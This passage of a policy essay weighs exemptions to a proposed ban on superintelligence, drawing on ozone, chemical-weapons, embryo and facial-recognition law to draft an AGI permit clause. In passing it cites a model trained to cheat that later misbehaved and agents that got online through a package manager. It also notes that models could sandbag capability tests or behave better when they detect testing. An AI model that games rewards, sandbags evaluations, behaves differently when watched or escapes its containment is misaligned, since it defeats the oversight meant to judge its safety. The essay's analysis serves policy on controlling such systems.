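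The British draft makes almost no allowance for such work. If Anthropic's experiment with a model trained to cheat had materially improved the model's hacking ability, the draft would presume a substantial risk of developing superintelligence, and the researchers would have to rely on a court finding their decision to proceed reasonable. The draft has no exception for small models or sealed laboratories.

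A limited exemption could fix this without changing the ban on superintelligence. It might cover models well below the most capable ones in use, kept on isolated hardware and open to inspection at any time. MAGIC includes an optional version, a "compute bank" that outside researchers could use remotely to work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and on formal proofs that a system will stay within set bounds.

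Whether safety research needs an exemption depends largely on whether lessons from weak models carry over to strong ones. Some probably do. Anthropic's experiment linked cheating in training to later misbehaviour, and that link may hold at larger scales. But a monitor that catches a clumsy model may miss a subtle one, and at some point researchers will say that the only real test of a control method is to build the next system and try the method on it. An exemption for that experiment would allow what the law is supposed to prevent, and the researchers would learn whether their method worked only after taking the risk. Some researchers don't want permission to try. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, told the Associated Press in a statement supporting the American bill that "we shouldn't be playing such games", as the Los Angeles Times reported.

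### National defence

Legislatures often exempt their armed forces from laws like this. The EU's AI Act, for instance, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The usual reasons are that armed forces need secrecy, that civilian regulators lack the expertise, and that a country that disarms alone may put itself at a disadvantage.

The military has a real case for an exemption from the limits on precursors. Read literally, the British draft would forbid GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to train a model that was better at breaking into networks on its own, even if the agency only wanted to find holes in the government's systems before a foreign power did. Attackers already have such tools, and human defenders may be too slow to keep up. Parliament could reasonably let an agency do this work in sealed facilities, supervised by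 a committee with access to the results.

The case for a military superintelligence is much weaker. If nobody can control the system, giving it to the military makes it more dangerous, because soldiers would connect it to weapons. If someone can control it, the state acquires the power that Lord Strasburger fears. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, therefore drafted a ban on "civilian or military" development. Foreign governments would also have to judge a secret defence programme by its possible uses. If a country forbade its companies to build superintelligence while its army kept trying, its rivals would see this more as nationalising the research than as banning it.

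### Defence against another country's system

Another possible exemption would apply only if a rival had built a superintelligence or was about to. Trump expressed the underlying idea crudely when he told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. The more careful argument is that if the owner of a superintelligence could control it and use it to dominate everyone else, a country with an absolute ban would have no way to counter a hostile state that got one first. Its citizens would then be worse off than if both countries had one.

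This reasoning holds only if the countries can control the systems they build. If neither can, a second system does not protect anybody from the first, and the world has two uncontrolled systems instead of one. So the exemption makes sense only to someone who thinks superintelligence can be controlled well enough to serve as a weapon, and most supporters of the ban start from the premise that it can't.

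The exemption would also be hard to time, because training takes months and the research before it takes years. A government that waited for proof of a foreign superintelligence would probably be too late, so to be useful the exemption would have to apply when the government merely suspected that a rival was close. Such suspicions are often wrong, and a project that begins because of one may continue after it is disproved. The United States began its atomic bomb programme largely because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near doing so. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost nobody followed him, and the United States used the bomb on Japan.

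Section 34 of the British draft offers a country in this position an alternative to building a matching system. It requires plans in case someone develops a superintelligence, in Britain or abroad. The plans must cover the response of the armed forces and police, the continuity of government and critical infrastructure, and coordination with the other "Five Eyes" states (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Officials would test them every six months. Such plans might help against a system that was still weak or confined to a few data centres. They would probably not help much against the kind of superintelligence Browne describes, but it isn't clear that anything would, including a British superintelligence finished six months later.

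A legislature that still wanted the exemption could at least take the decision away from the ministers who would run the project. It could require a vote in Parliament or Congress for each stage. It could also adopt a rule that Rotblat's colleagues did not have, under which the permission would expire if the intelligence reports used to justify it proved false.

### Who gains from being the exception

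An exemption is worth more when fewer people have it. If one company could lawfully build systems that its competitors could not, its monopoly would be stronger than a patent, which expires and which rivals can invent around. The company would also have unusual influence over its regulator. ControlAI's American brief suggests funding the agency through fees from the companies it supervises, as the US Food and Drug Administration partly does. That may work with many applicants, but an agency with only one would depend for its income on a company it might have to shut down.

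Reserving the exemption for the state avoids handing public power to shareholders. A 2025 bill from the American senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy develop options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", according to the copy on congress.wiki. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists among its grand challenges a "human takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence", and a president or prime minister might attempt one. Elections and courts restrain governments partly because governments depend on soldiers, officials and taxpayers who can refuse to cooperate. A leader whose AI did the work of all three would depend on them much less.

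MAGIC is the most serious attempt to get round this, because no single country would own the result. *Taking control* (2023) presents it as a form of democratic oversight. Such a monopoly has one large advantage, even for someone who thinks the danger lies in the system's existence. If the ban on everyone else holds, the researchers would have no competitors and could go slowly or stop, which would make their project safer than several rushed ones.

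The democratic part is less convincing. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that wide participation conflicts with security, and they propose that many countries join the moratorium while only a few strictly vetted people take part in the most advanced research. Most member states would give up their own projects without seeing inside the one that remained. The staff would face prison for disclosing secrets and could not take similar work elsewhere. These rules might keep the weights from leaking, but they would also discourage employees from warning the public.

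Hausenloy and colleagues promise to share scientific breakthroughs and economic gains among all members. A new drug or solar cell design is easy to share because copying the information costs almost nothing, but control of the system is harder to share. A country that received every cure MAGIC discovered would still have no say if the people running MAGIC decided to use the system for something else.

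Anyone who holds the only exemption benefits from keeping the ban on everyone else. In Miotti's draft treaty, the international agency that researches powerful AI would also adjust the threshold above which others may not build, and would judge when the evidence justified lifting it. The agency might keep the threshold low to protect its monopoly, or might overrate the safety of its own systems because its staff had spent years on them. Giving the research to one body and decisions about the threshold to another would reduce both risks.

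## How have other laws written "forbidden except where essential"?

Lawmakers have written exemptions into strict bans involving ozone-depleting gases, nerve agents, human embryos and police cameras. Some exemptions have stayed tiny or disappeared, but one now covers about 8,000 tonnes a year of a gas that its treaty has otherwise almost eliminated.

### The essential-use test

The Montreal Protocol required rich countries to stop producing CFCs by 1996, but some asthma inhalers still used them as a propellant. Its members had agreed a test for exceptions in 1992. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, a use is essential only if it meets two conditions:

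- it is "necessary for the health, safety or is critical for the functioning of society", including its cultural and intellectual life;
- no available alternative is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for health and the environment.

Even then, a country may produce the chemical only if it has taken every economically feasible step to reduce use and emissions, and if existing stocks and recycled supplies are not enough.

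Governments, rather than companies, apply for exemptions, and for most chemicals they must do so at least nine months before the meeting that decides. An international panel of technical experts then recommends how much to allow, for how long, and what steps would bring a substitute to market sooner. In later years it also reports which uses are no longer essential. The member countries make the final decision together.

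The Ozone Secretariat's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions* lists 13,870 tonnes of CFCs for 1996, 258 tonnes for 2015 and none since. But exemptions rose from 682 tonnes in 2009 to 2,488 in 2010, probably because the ban took effect in developing countries that year and their inhaler manufacturers needed exemptions for the first time.

Refusals had little to do with the decline. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I*, governments asked in one round for 3,269.75 tonnes for inhalers in 2005, and the members approved 3,268. The other 1.75 tonnes were Hungary's, and the panel could not make a recommendation on them, partly because the nomination looked like a request from a single company.

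It seems to have mattered more that each exemption expired. Governments had to keep explaining why they still needed CFCs, while manufacturers were developing inhalers that used other propellants. The members also began to insist on phase-out plans. A decision quoted by the Ozone Secretariat set a deadline for rich countries to file one for CFC inhalers whose only active ingredient was salbutamol, a common asthma drug. A country that missed the deadline would get no more CFCs for essential uses.

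### Methyl bromide

Farmers use methyl bromide, another gas that destroys ozone, to kill pests in soil and stored crops. The treaty banned most uses in rich countries from 2005 and in developing countries from 2015, with exemptions for "critical" uses. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6* sets a looser test for these exemptions than the one for CFCs. A use is critical if going without the gas would cause "a significant market disruption" and no feasible alternative suits the crop and the local conditions. The applicant country decides whether the use meets both conditions. The expert panel reviews the claim about alternatives, but the decision does not require it to review the claim about market disruption.

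For 2005, governments submitted more than 140 applications for about 18,700 tonnes of methyl bromide, and the members approved 16,050, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). The United States received 9,553 tonnes, about 60% of the total. The rules allow new production only when stocks are insufficient, but American companies reported holding 12,994 tonnes in 2004, more than the country's whole exemption for 2005. The panel points out that the stocks' private owners may not make them available to the farmers who need them, but the condition evidently did little to stop new production.

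The exemptions shrank anyway.

| Year | CFCs, essential uses (tonnes) | Methyl bromide, critical uses (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 13,870 | not yet banned |
| 2005 | 3,321 | 16,050 |
| 2009 | 682 | 5,255 |
| 2015 | 258 | 745 |
| 2024 | none | 3.9 |
| 2025 | none | 2.85 |

The panel treated the last approved amount as the baseline for the next application, and recommended less wherever it thought farmers could switch. Rich countries also had to show they had research programmes to develop and introduce substitutes. By the end, the only users were growers of young strawberry plants on Prince Edward Island, Canada. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8* gave them 2.85 tonnes for 2025 and noted Canada's commitment not to apply for 2026. According to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Progress Report* (2026), no country applied in 2026. A loose test with annual renewal therefore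 ended the exemption, but it took twenty years.

The treaty also exempts methyl bromide used for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, such as fumigating logs so that they don't carry beetles to another country. Unlike the critical-use exemption, this one has no cap or expiry date, and nobody has to apply to the other members. Countries reported about 8,000 tonnes of this use in 2024, roughly 2,000 times the amount exempted for critical uses that year.

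Because the exemption depends on a category, countries have a reason to classify uses generously. The United States is the only country that counts treating the soil of plant nurseries as quarantine. Everywhere else, the ban forced growers to give up the same treatment. American nurseries used up to 1,476 tonnes in 2009, about a third of the country's critical-use exemption for that year. The panel has no accurate recent figure.

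A country can sharply reduce its use of the gas if it wants to. New Zealand cut its quarantine use from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024 by capturing the gas, stripping bark from logs and using other fumigants, though it also moved some of the fumigation to India. The only American producer has said it will stop making the gas at the end of 2026, so a business decision may reduce use under this exemption before the treaty's members do.

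### Nerve agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons outright. It allows countries to keep small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin and VX, so that they can test gas masks, detectors and antidotes. The treaty lists these chemicals in its Schedule 1.

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* permits a country to use Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in amounts that the purpose justifies. The country may never hold more than one tonne in total or acquire more than one tonne in a year. Most production must take place at a single small facility, with reaction vessels of no more than 100 litres and production lines that are not set up to run continuously. A few other sites may make up to 10 kilograms a year each. Laboratories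 that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine need not declare it to the international inspectors.

Each country approves its own facilities, and no international panel considers whether a project is worthwhile. The country must describe a new main facility at least 180 days before it opens, report its production plans before each year begins, and let inspectors in. Because the purposes are broad and the exemption never expires, the quantity limits are the main constraint.

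The exemption has remained very small. The OPCW, which enforces the treaty, counts 24 countries that have declared Schedule 1 facilities (*Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production*, 2025). Its inspectors visited 11 such facilities in 2024 (OPCW, 2025). While countries were destroying more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, they withdrew 2.913 tonnes for permitted purposes, or about 0.004%.

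Britain has one declared site, the government laboratory at Porton Down. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) reports that 11 organisations had individual licences to handle these chemicals for medicine or research, and only two of them could produce any.

The caps explain only part of this success, because there is little demand for chemicals such as sarin. The British report notes that Schedule 1 chemicals have very few peaceful uses. Methyl bromide, by contrast, had thousands of paying users, whose governments argued on their behalf every year. An exemption for advanced AI would face pressure much more like that from the strawberry growers, but backed by far more money.

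### Embryos and clones

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 forbids anyone to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence. To license research, the regulator must consider it "necessary or desirable" for a purpose on a statutory list, such as learning about serious disease or treating infertility. "Desirable" is a broad standard, but the regulator must also be satisfied that the research needs to use embryos. A research licence lasts at most three years.

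No licence can authorise work on an embryo after the primitive streak appears. The streak is the first visible sign of the body's axis, and the Act treats it as appearing no later than day 14. The limit applies even to research that might cure a disease.

The list of purposes has grown while the time limit has stayed the same. The 1990 Act had five purposes, and regulations in 2001 added three, mainly to allow stem-cell research into serious diseases. Ministers could add purposes by regulation with Parliament's approval, but changing the 14-day limit would take a new Act. The limit was also easy to keep for a long time because nobody could grow an embryo for 14 days. Two teams came close in 2016, and in 2024 the regulator proposed extending the limit to 28 days. Even with the added purposes, the exemption has usually covered no more than a few dozen licensed projects at once.

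Biologists have since found a way to study later development without breaking the rule. They use stem cells to grow structures that resemble embryos but fall outside the Act's definition, so the 14-day limit does not apply. British scientists responded in 2024 with a voluntary code. An AI law could easily have the same problem if a new training method produced dangerous systems that the law's definitions did not cover.

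British law bans reproductive cloning without exemption, even to treat infertility or for research. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 did not cover cloned embryos, because it defined an embryo by fertilisation. Less than three weeks later, Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison. Parliament later replaced that Act with equivalent rules in the 1990 Act.

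Parliament did not ban the technique, however, and in 2004 the regulator licensed a team in Newcastle to clone human embryos for stem-cell research. The ban applies to a single physical act, and a doctor always knows whether she is performing it. Researchers can therefore do work that stops just short of that act without much legal risk. An equivalent act is hard to find for AI. A cloned embryo cannot become a child without a womb, but a developer can run a trained model with only the kind of chips it already has.

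### Live facial recognition

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act forbids police to use live facial recognition in public places unless it is "strictly necessary" to find missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to locate suspects in serious crimes. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

The Act lists 16 kinds of serious crime, and the offence must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have covered 32 kinds of crime and set the threshold at three years. The European Parliament voted in 2023 for no exceptions, and this list was part of the eventual compromise.

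A judge or an independent authority must authorise each use in advance, with limits on the time, the place and the people sought. In urgent cases the police may start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop at once and delete the results. The exemption applies only in countries that have passed their own law allowing it, and those laws may be stricter than the EU's.

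National authorities have to report their use every year, but the ban is less than two years old, so there is no long record to compare with the one for methyl bromide. One weakness is that the ban covers only live identification, and police who run recorded footage through the same software later face looser rules. In March 2025 Hungary allowed its police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, including Budapest Pride. Attending one was a minor offence, far less serious than the offences listed in the AI Act. Much of the argument over whether this was legal concerned how quickly the police could get a match, because that determined whether the system counted as "real-time".

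### A draft clause for AGI

The clause below borrows from all four laws. It would let an authority lift a compute threshold for a particular project but would allow no exemptions from the ban on superintelligence, because the case for exempting its precursors is much stronger.

1. The Authority may permit a named applicant to train one AI system above the compute threshold for a stated purpose. It may not permit anyone to develop superintelligence or to pursue automated AI research.
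2. The applicant must prove that:
   - the system is necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society;
   - no existing model, narrower system or other method could achieve the purpose without unacceptable delay;
   - the purpose requires the amount of compute requested and a system as general as the one proposed;
   - the applicant can keep every copy of the system secure from the start of training until deletion.
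3. An independent panel must review all of these claims and publish its advice before the Authority decides.
4. A permit lasts 12 months, or until an adequate substitute becomes available if that is sooner. The holder must then delete the system unless the Authority has granted a new permit.
5. An Act of Parliament must fix the total compute that all permits together may allow in any year.

Subsection 2 follows the essential-use test but emphasizes that the system itself must be necessary, not just its goal, because almost any laboratory can name an important goal. It omits the word "desirable" for the same reason, and omits any reference to market disruption because every AI company could show that a refusal would hurt its market.

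The permit expires because annual renewal seems to have shrunk the CFC exemption more than refusals did. The overall cap comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. As with the 14-day rule, changing the cap would take an Act, so a minister under pressure from an applicant could not raise it alone. The clause has no standing category like quarantine, because companies would be tempted to describe their projects to fit it.

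The clause also has no emergency route. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7* lets a country facing an emergency use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide after notifying the treaty's secretariat, and the other members review the case afterwards. A late review is tolerable there because 20 tonnes can do only limited damage, as can a camera that has run for a day. A review that began after someone had trained and copied a dangerous model might come too late to help.

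The least satisfactory phrase is "unacceptable delay", which gives the Authority wide discretion. But a clause without it would be worse, because it would either reject every project that had a slower alternative, however many people died waiting, or accept any project that saved even a week.

### An application to design antibiotics

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a laboratory applies to use 5 × 10^26 to train a general model on scientific papers, bacterial genomes and chemical data. The laboratory wants the model to design antibiotics for infections that existing drugs no longer cure.

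The goal is important. A large international study in *The Lancet* estimated that drug-resistant bacteria directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019. But the laboratory must also show that the system is necessary, and a shortage of designs may not be the main obstacle. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy less than a year later. Doctors keep new antibiotics in reserve to slow resistance, so the drugs sell poorly. If poor sales are the reason patients lack new antibiotics, paying companies to develop the candidates they already have might save more lives than a larger model would.

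The application also seems to have trouble with substitutes. Developers can get a drug to Phase 3 trials, the large final stage of testing before approval, without a general model trained above the threshold. The company Insilico Medicine used specialised AI software to choose a protein involved in lung scarring and to design a drug, rentosertib, that blocks it. In a trial with 71 patients, lung capacity improved in those on the highest dose and declined slightly in those on a placebo. Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial on 9 September 2026.

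Rentosertib is only one drug, it treats scarring rather than infection, and Phase 3 trials often fail. Antibiotic research offers closer evidence. In 2020 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a small model trained on about 2,300 molecules to find halicin, which cured mice of a highly resistant infection. In 2025 a team there used generative AI to design two new compounds that worked in mice against drug-resistant gonorrhoea and MRSA. None of these is an approved drug, but together they make it difficult to claim that narrow tools cannot discover new antibiotics.

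The laboratory could reply that its system would be faster. That might be true of the design stage, but rentosertib's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years even if the trial goes well, and a larger model would not make patients respond sooner. The laboratory's best argument is probably that a larger model might choose candidates that fail less often, which could save years. The panel should ask for evidence of this from smaller models.

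Such evidence would also help settle how much compute the project needs. The laboratory could train several models below the threshold and measure how often the molecules they propose kill bacteria. Suppose 10% work for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and each tenfold increase in compute adds one percentage point. Five times the compute is about 0.7 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would reach about 10.7%. That is seven more successes per 1,000 molecules, which the laboratory could also get by testing another 70 molecules from the smaller model.

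The laboratory might answer, perhaps correctly, that new abilities sometimes appear suddenly and that small models cannot reveal them. But the clause requires the applicant to resolve the doubt, and this argument would justify any amount of compute for any purpose. It is also a reason to worry about what else the larger model could do.

To contain the model, the training hall should have no outside connection at all. A promise to stay offline wouldn't be enough, since OpenAI's agents got online through a package manager. Only molecular structures should leave the hall, and chemists should check them for poisons first. Employees are harder to contain than the network, because one could carry the model out on a portable drive. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which would fit on one.

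After 12 months the laboratory would have spent a great deal of money and would probably ask to keep its model. The panel should treat this as a new question, because the laboratory would no longer need to train the system, only to keep using it. The panel could require the laboratory to use the large model to train a small one that only proposes antibiotics, and then delete the original. The small model would be the equivalent of the substitutes that inhaler manufacturers had to develop.

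On these facts the Authority should refuse. The laboratory could reapply if it had tried narrower tools on a particular kind of bacterium and could show why they had failed and why scale would help. Critics could object that hardly any application would succeed under such a clause. That seems right for drug design at the moment, because the alternatives are good, but it would be less true of a problem on which narrow systems had made no progress for years.

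### Why a model is not like a tonne of gas

The Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention both control chemicals, which can be measured by weight. Someone who wants a second tonne of methyl bromide has to make or buy it, and each tonne can be used only once. An AI model can be used repeatedly, and anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost. If the Authority allowed one system and a thief took it, a thousand copies could exist by the end of the week, and none would breach an annual cap that counted only training.

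This weakens several parts of the draft clause. The cap in subsection 5 limits how many powerful systems permit holders create, but not how many copies exist. Expiry is also less reliable for AI than for CFCs. If a country's permission to use CFCs ends and it makes no more, its supply eventually runs out. A laboratory can prove that it has erased a particular disk, but nobody can prove that no other copy of the system survives.

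Chemists also know what sarin does before they make it. The treaty can therefore name the chemical and set a limit in advance, whereas the Authority would have to approve a training run before anyone knew everything the resulting model could do. Permits could partly address this by requiring tests at fixed points during training and an automatic stop if the model showed a listed skill. But a model that deliberately underperformed on the tests could still pass them.

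The treaty's 100-litre limit on reaction vessels may be a more useful precedent than its one-tonne cap because it restricts equipment, which nobody can copy for free. An AI law could similarly require all exempt training to take place at one site with a fixed number of chips. At 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second, the antibiotics run would take about 290 days, which would give inspectors time to examine partly trained versions. But someone who stole the finished model could run it elsewhere, because running a model takes far less hardware than training one.

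Members of the ozone treaties could also correct their mistakes. They approved too much methyl bromide for 2005, given the stocks that American companies held, and compensated by approving less in later years. An authority that wrongly exempted a powerful AI model could refuse the next application, but it might have no way to recover the first model. The test for exempting AI should therefore be stricter than the one for inhalers, even where the purpose is just as good.

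## Should the ban be permanent or end when conditions are met?

An exemption allows one project to build AGI, whereas lifting the ban allows everyone to. Restoring the ban later would not undo a system somebody had built in the meantime. The state therefore needs to write the rule for ending the ban at least as carefully as the rule for exemptions.

The American bill would ban superintelligence with no end date and no conditions for lifting the ban. According to the summary from Sanders and Casar, it would also pause other advanced AI until a new federal regulator is "up and running" and has set rules and a process for reviewing models. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a third design, a ban with stated conditions for lifting it.

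| Restriction | What could end it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on superintelligence | A new Act of Congress | It continues |
| US pause on other advanced AI | A working regulator with rules in place | It continues |
| The Statement's prohibition | Nothing, before scientific consensus and public support | It continues |
| A ban with a fixed end date | The date | It lapses |

### A pause until someone writes the rules

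The American pause would end once a new department adopted rules, a condition that is easy to check but has little to do with safety. The department could meet it within months by adopting weak rules, or it could delay indefinitely. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act gave financial regulators nine months to write rules on bankers' bonuses, and more than ten years later they had not finished. The president would choose the head of the department, and so could probably end the pause quickly, or could prolong it by leaving the rules unfinished.

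The US government tried something similar in biology in October 2014, when it paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department published a framework for reviewing proposals. Officials had settled how to examine the experiments, but nobody had shown in those three years that they were safe. Having a review process may be a good enough reason to allow AI systems whose dangers a reviewer can estimate from the plans, but it would be a poor reason to allow superintelligence.

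### The Statement's two conditions

The Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They want governments to keep it until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead.

Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the best-known signatories, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, and people who agree on little else, such as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories soon after the launch.

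The Future of Life Institute has published two different signature totals for its *Statement on Superintelligence*, so the current number is unclear. In mid-2026 the statement's page showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute's list of open letters showed 134,015. Neither figure measures scientific consensus or public support, since anyone with an email address can sign.

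The signatories ask governments not to lift the prohibition before both conditions hold, so a government could keep it afterwards. Scientists must also agree that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, not just that it can be, so a method that worked in a careful laboratory would not be enough if the companies about to use it were careless.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the proposal, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. That describes the safety condition well, but the requirement for public support goes further. A public that believed superintelligence was safe could still keep the prohibition in force because people did not want to lose their jobs.

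Sanders quoted the Statement, including its conditions, in the findings of his March bill on data centres, but the ban he proposed in September leaves out the conditions.

### Who decides that scientists agree?

An expert panel could decide when the ban ends. The American bill would create an advisory board of AI experts, though the sponsors' summary gives it no role in ending the ban. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe how the Statement's prohibition might work in practice. They cite a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

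A panel with the same spread of opinion as the respondents would be far from a consensus that superintelligence is safe. But 62% of the respondents put the risk below 10%, so the same panel would vote to lift the ban if the law required only a simple majority and treated any risk under 10% as acceptable. A statute therefore has to specify both the required majority and the acceptable level of risk, because otherwise the whole decision would be left to the panel.

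Governments can also replace a panel they dislike. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises on vaccines and appointed new ones. National academies of science could instead choose the members for fixed terms, and the law could bar anyone who owns shares in an AI company. The share rule would exclude many of the people who know the systems best, but the panel could still call them as witnesses.

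Because evidence is more reliable than opinion, the law could also require a demonstration that the system is safe. Testing alone would not provide one. If a system passes *n* independent tests without doing anything dangerous, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 30,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a system that handled a million tasks a day would do something dangerous about 100 times a day.

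Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. A model that can detect a test and behaves better during it would make the calculation invalid, however many tests the developer ran. A convincing demonstration would also have to explain why the system behaves as it does, but Scher and colleagues describe the inner workings of current models as effectively opaque. They want a halt for as long as it takes to solve the problem, potentially decades.

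The third option is a vote of the legislature. Under Sanders's data centre bill, construction could resume only after Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended the moratorium in one of those laws. The conditions range from federal approval of AI products before release to protection against higher electricity bills. The express termination requirement would stop a company from arguing in court that Congress had met the conditions by accident. But the list would not bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions.

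Legislators are poor judges of whether a system is safe, but they have a better claim than scientists to decide whether the country should accept the remaining risk. A sensible law would therefore require a developer to submit its evidence to the panel, which would publish a finding. The legislature would vote only if the finding was favourable. The permission should cover only the design the panel examined, because proof that one system is controllable is little evidence that a competitor's system is.

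### What counts as public support?

Opinion polls are the cheapest way to measure public support, and campaigners already rely on them. In January 2025 YouGov questioned about 2,300 British adults for ControlAI. The Future of Life Institute later published a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside the Statement. It also released a survey with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), for which pollsters presented 1,004 likely American voters with pairs of opposing statements on 19 and 20 February.

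| Poll | What respondents supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, January 2025 | Making developers prove that systems are safe before release | 87% |
| Britain, January 2025 | Outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% |
| US, October 2025 | "Robust regulation" | 73% |
| US, October 2025 | No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable | 64% |
| US, October 2025 | The status quo of unregulated development | 5% |
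| US, February 2026 | Human oversight of AI | Over 80% |

The British results are the most useful here because the same people answered both questions. Support fell by 27 percentage points when the question changed from proving safety to outlawing development, far more than the sampling error of about two points for a poll of this size. The February question is the least useful because hardly anyone would choose the opposite of human oversight.

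Max Tegmark, the institute's president, interpreted the October poll more boldly, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% who supported the status quo from 100. But at least 31% of the sample chose neither the status quo nor a wait for scientific agreement, and some of them may have been unsure.

The 64% is also ambiguous. The institute's summary of the results, quoted in a comment on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), refers to proof of safety rather than scientific agreement. It also includes in the 64% people who think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. The figure combines supporters of a permanent ban with supporters of a conditional one, so a legislator choosing between the two can learn very little from it.

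Campaign groups that want tighter limits on AI commissioned all three polls, and none of the questions in the table mentions a drawback, such as a slower search for cures. A law that relied on polling should set the question in advance, include the main benefits and drawbacks in it, and have a national statistics office run the poll. It should also require the same result more than once, perhaps a year apart, so that one alarming or exciting month could not decide the matter. Even then, a poll measures what people tell a stranger when their answers have no consequences for them. A referendum on a particular proposal would be better evidence of consent, though the United States has no national referendums.

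### Marcus's objection

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, opposed the American bill on the day its sponsors announced it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the country may need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, and he wants a federal AI agency. But he opposes a "permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI". He thinks it is too broad, would guarantee that the United States falls behind, and focuses too much on hypothetical risks at the expense of present ones.

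Marcus prefers wording from Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who proposed the compute caps. Under that wording, companies could build systems that combined more intelligence, generality and autonomy once they could "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they had sufficient alignment, control and oversight.

His strongest point is that a published standard would give companies a commercial reason to pay for research on controlling superintelligence. Under the American bill, a company that learned how to control a superintelligence could not use the discovery to build one unless it also persuaded Congress to change the law.

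The rest of Marcus's case is weaker. Aguirre's standard might also keep superintelligence illegal for decades, if nobody could meet it, so the two proposals differ more in who could end the ban than in how long it would last. Marcus would leave that decision to an agency, which could respond to new evidence faster than Congress but might also yield to pressure from a president or a large company. He calls the sponsors naive about how hard it is to benchmark AI, but that difficulty is a bigger problem for his own proposal, because an authority applying Aguirre's test would have to measure a system's abilities and also judge whether its safeguards were sufficient.

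Some of the bill's supporters might accept a ban that ends when conditions are met. The Los Angeles Times quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill, saying that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". In the podcast interview that Reason cites, Casar said his narrower ban on recursive self-improvement would last "until we have better control on the situation".

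### Preparing for the end

A supporter of a permanent ban can reply to Marcus that companies would prepare for any end date. They could stockpile chips, hire researchers and plan a training run for the day the ban ends. If the compute needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, as Epoch estimated, it would halve 7.5 times during a five-year ban. A company could then do with one chip what had taken about 180 when the ban began. Several years of progress might arrive at once, leaving little time to test the results.

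The calculation assumes that research on training methods continues during the ban, which a strict law would try to prevent. But a company that knows when it can use the results has much more reason to continue such research, perhaps abroad or under another name.

There is little direct evidence on this question. TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* reports that Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and then founded an AI laboratory, xAI. Musk did not break a pause, because none took effect. His example suggests only that people can support a short pause and still intend to compete.

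The reply is much stronger against a ban that ends on a set date than against one that ends when a condition is met, because companies can't schedule a training run for the day scientists agree if they don't know when that will be. Companies would still make general preparations and have a motive to influence the panel, but a permanent ban would give them much the same motive to lobby Congress.

### Expiry and review

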